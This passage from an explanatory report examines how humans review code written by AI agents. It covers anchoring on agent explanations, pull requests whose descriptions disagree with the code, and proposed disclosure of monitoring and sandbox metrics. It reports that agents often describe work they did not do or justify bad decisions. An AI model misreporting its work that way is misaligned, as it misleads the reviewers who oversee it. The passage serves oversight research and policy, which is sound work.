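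The evidence on anchoring is indirect. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers were given reviews written by a language model. They found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to particular places, much as an agent's explanation might, but did not come from the agent that wrote the code.

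Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 people to review code and decide whether to accept a proposed correction. They accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. Labelling the correction as the work of a person or an AI made no clear difference. This suggests that people rely on a ready-made answer when code is hard to follow, regardless of who wrote the answer. If so, a warning that an AI wrote the code would do little to prevent this anchoring.

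Reviewers notice some bad explanations. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 changes by AI agents and found 406 with descriptions that seriously disagreed with the code. Projects accepted 28% of these, compared with 80% of the others. This gap suggests that reviewers did not simply believe the descriptions, although the changes may have had other faults too. The most common mismatch was a description of something the agent had not done, which is fairly easy to check. The study did not count descriptions that match the code exactly but justify a bad decision, which worry Carlucci and colleagues more.

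None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give two groups of reviewers the same changes, some with planted defects, and show one group the explanation first and the other the code first.

There is less evidence on whether agent-written code is becoming the standard. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' changes contained nearly twice as much redundant code as people's, yet reviewers' comments on them were no more negative in tone. If reviewers tolerate this redundancy, it could spread in the way the FRAM analysis suggests. But tone is a poor guide to judgement, since a polite reviewer can still reject a change. Asking reviewers to judge the same set of old changes every six months would be a better test of whether their standards had moved.

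The spread may also be slower than the volume of AI-written changes suggests. The customer support company's codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million during the study. Even if AI had written every added line, those lines would make up only 38% of the codebase, not counting any older lines it rewrote. New projects could become almost entirely agent-written much sooner.

Because AI use was already rising when each of three models was released, He and colleagues were unable to separate the releases' effects on developers' output. To test the pattern that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a developer would have to compare its monitor's misses and false alarms just before and just after a model update.

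### What developers could disclose

California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act already require developers to publish safety frameworks, but a framework can't show whether a safeguard works as well as it did last year. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to report some operational measures regularly:

- the share of agent activity that the monitoring covers;
- the time from an alert to an intervention;
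- the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity;
- the quality of a sample of reviews;
- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox restrictions (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running code).

Some of this would be sensitive, so they propose that developers publish totals or redacted figures and give the details in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. Developers have already published a few such numbers voluntarily. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitoring covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and led to about 1,000 moderately serious escalations in five months.

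The customer support company's experience is a good argument for these measures. The ratio of changes to reviewers would have shown the strain on reviewers, which managers could have missed if they saw only that changes per developer had doubled and the revert rate was flat.

Review quality is probably the most important item on the list and the hardest to report honestly. A company can raise the share of changes with a human review by having people click "approve" more often. It would learn more by having engineers re-examine a random sample of merged changes they had not seen before. A clean sample has limits, though, as with the agent's 10,000 clean runs. If the engineers found no serious defect in 300 changes, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 500 changes a quarter for a developer that merges 50,000.
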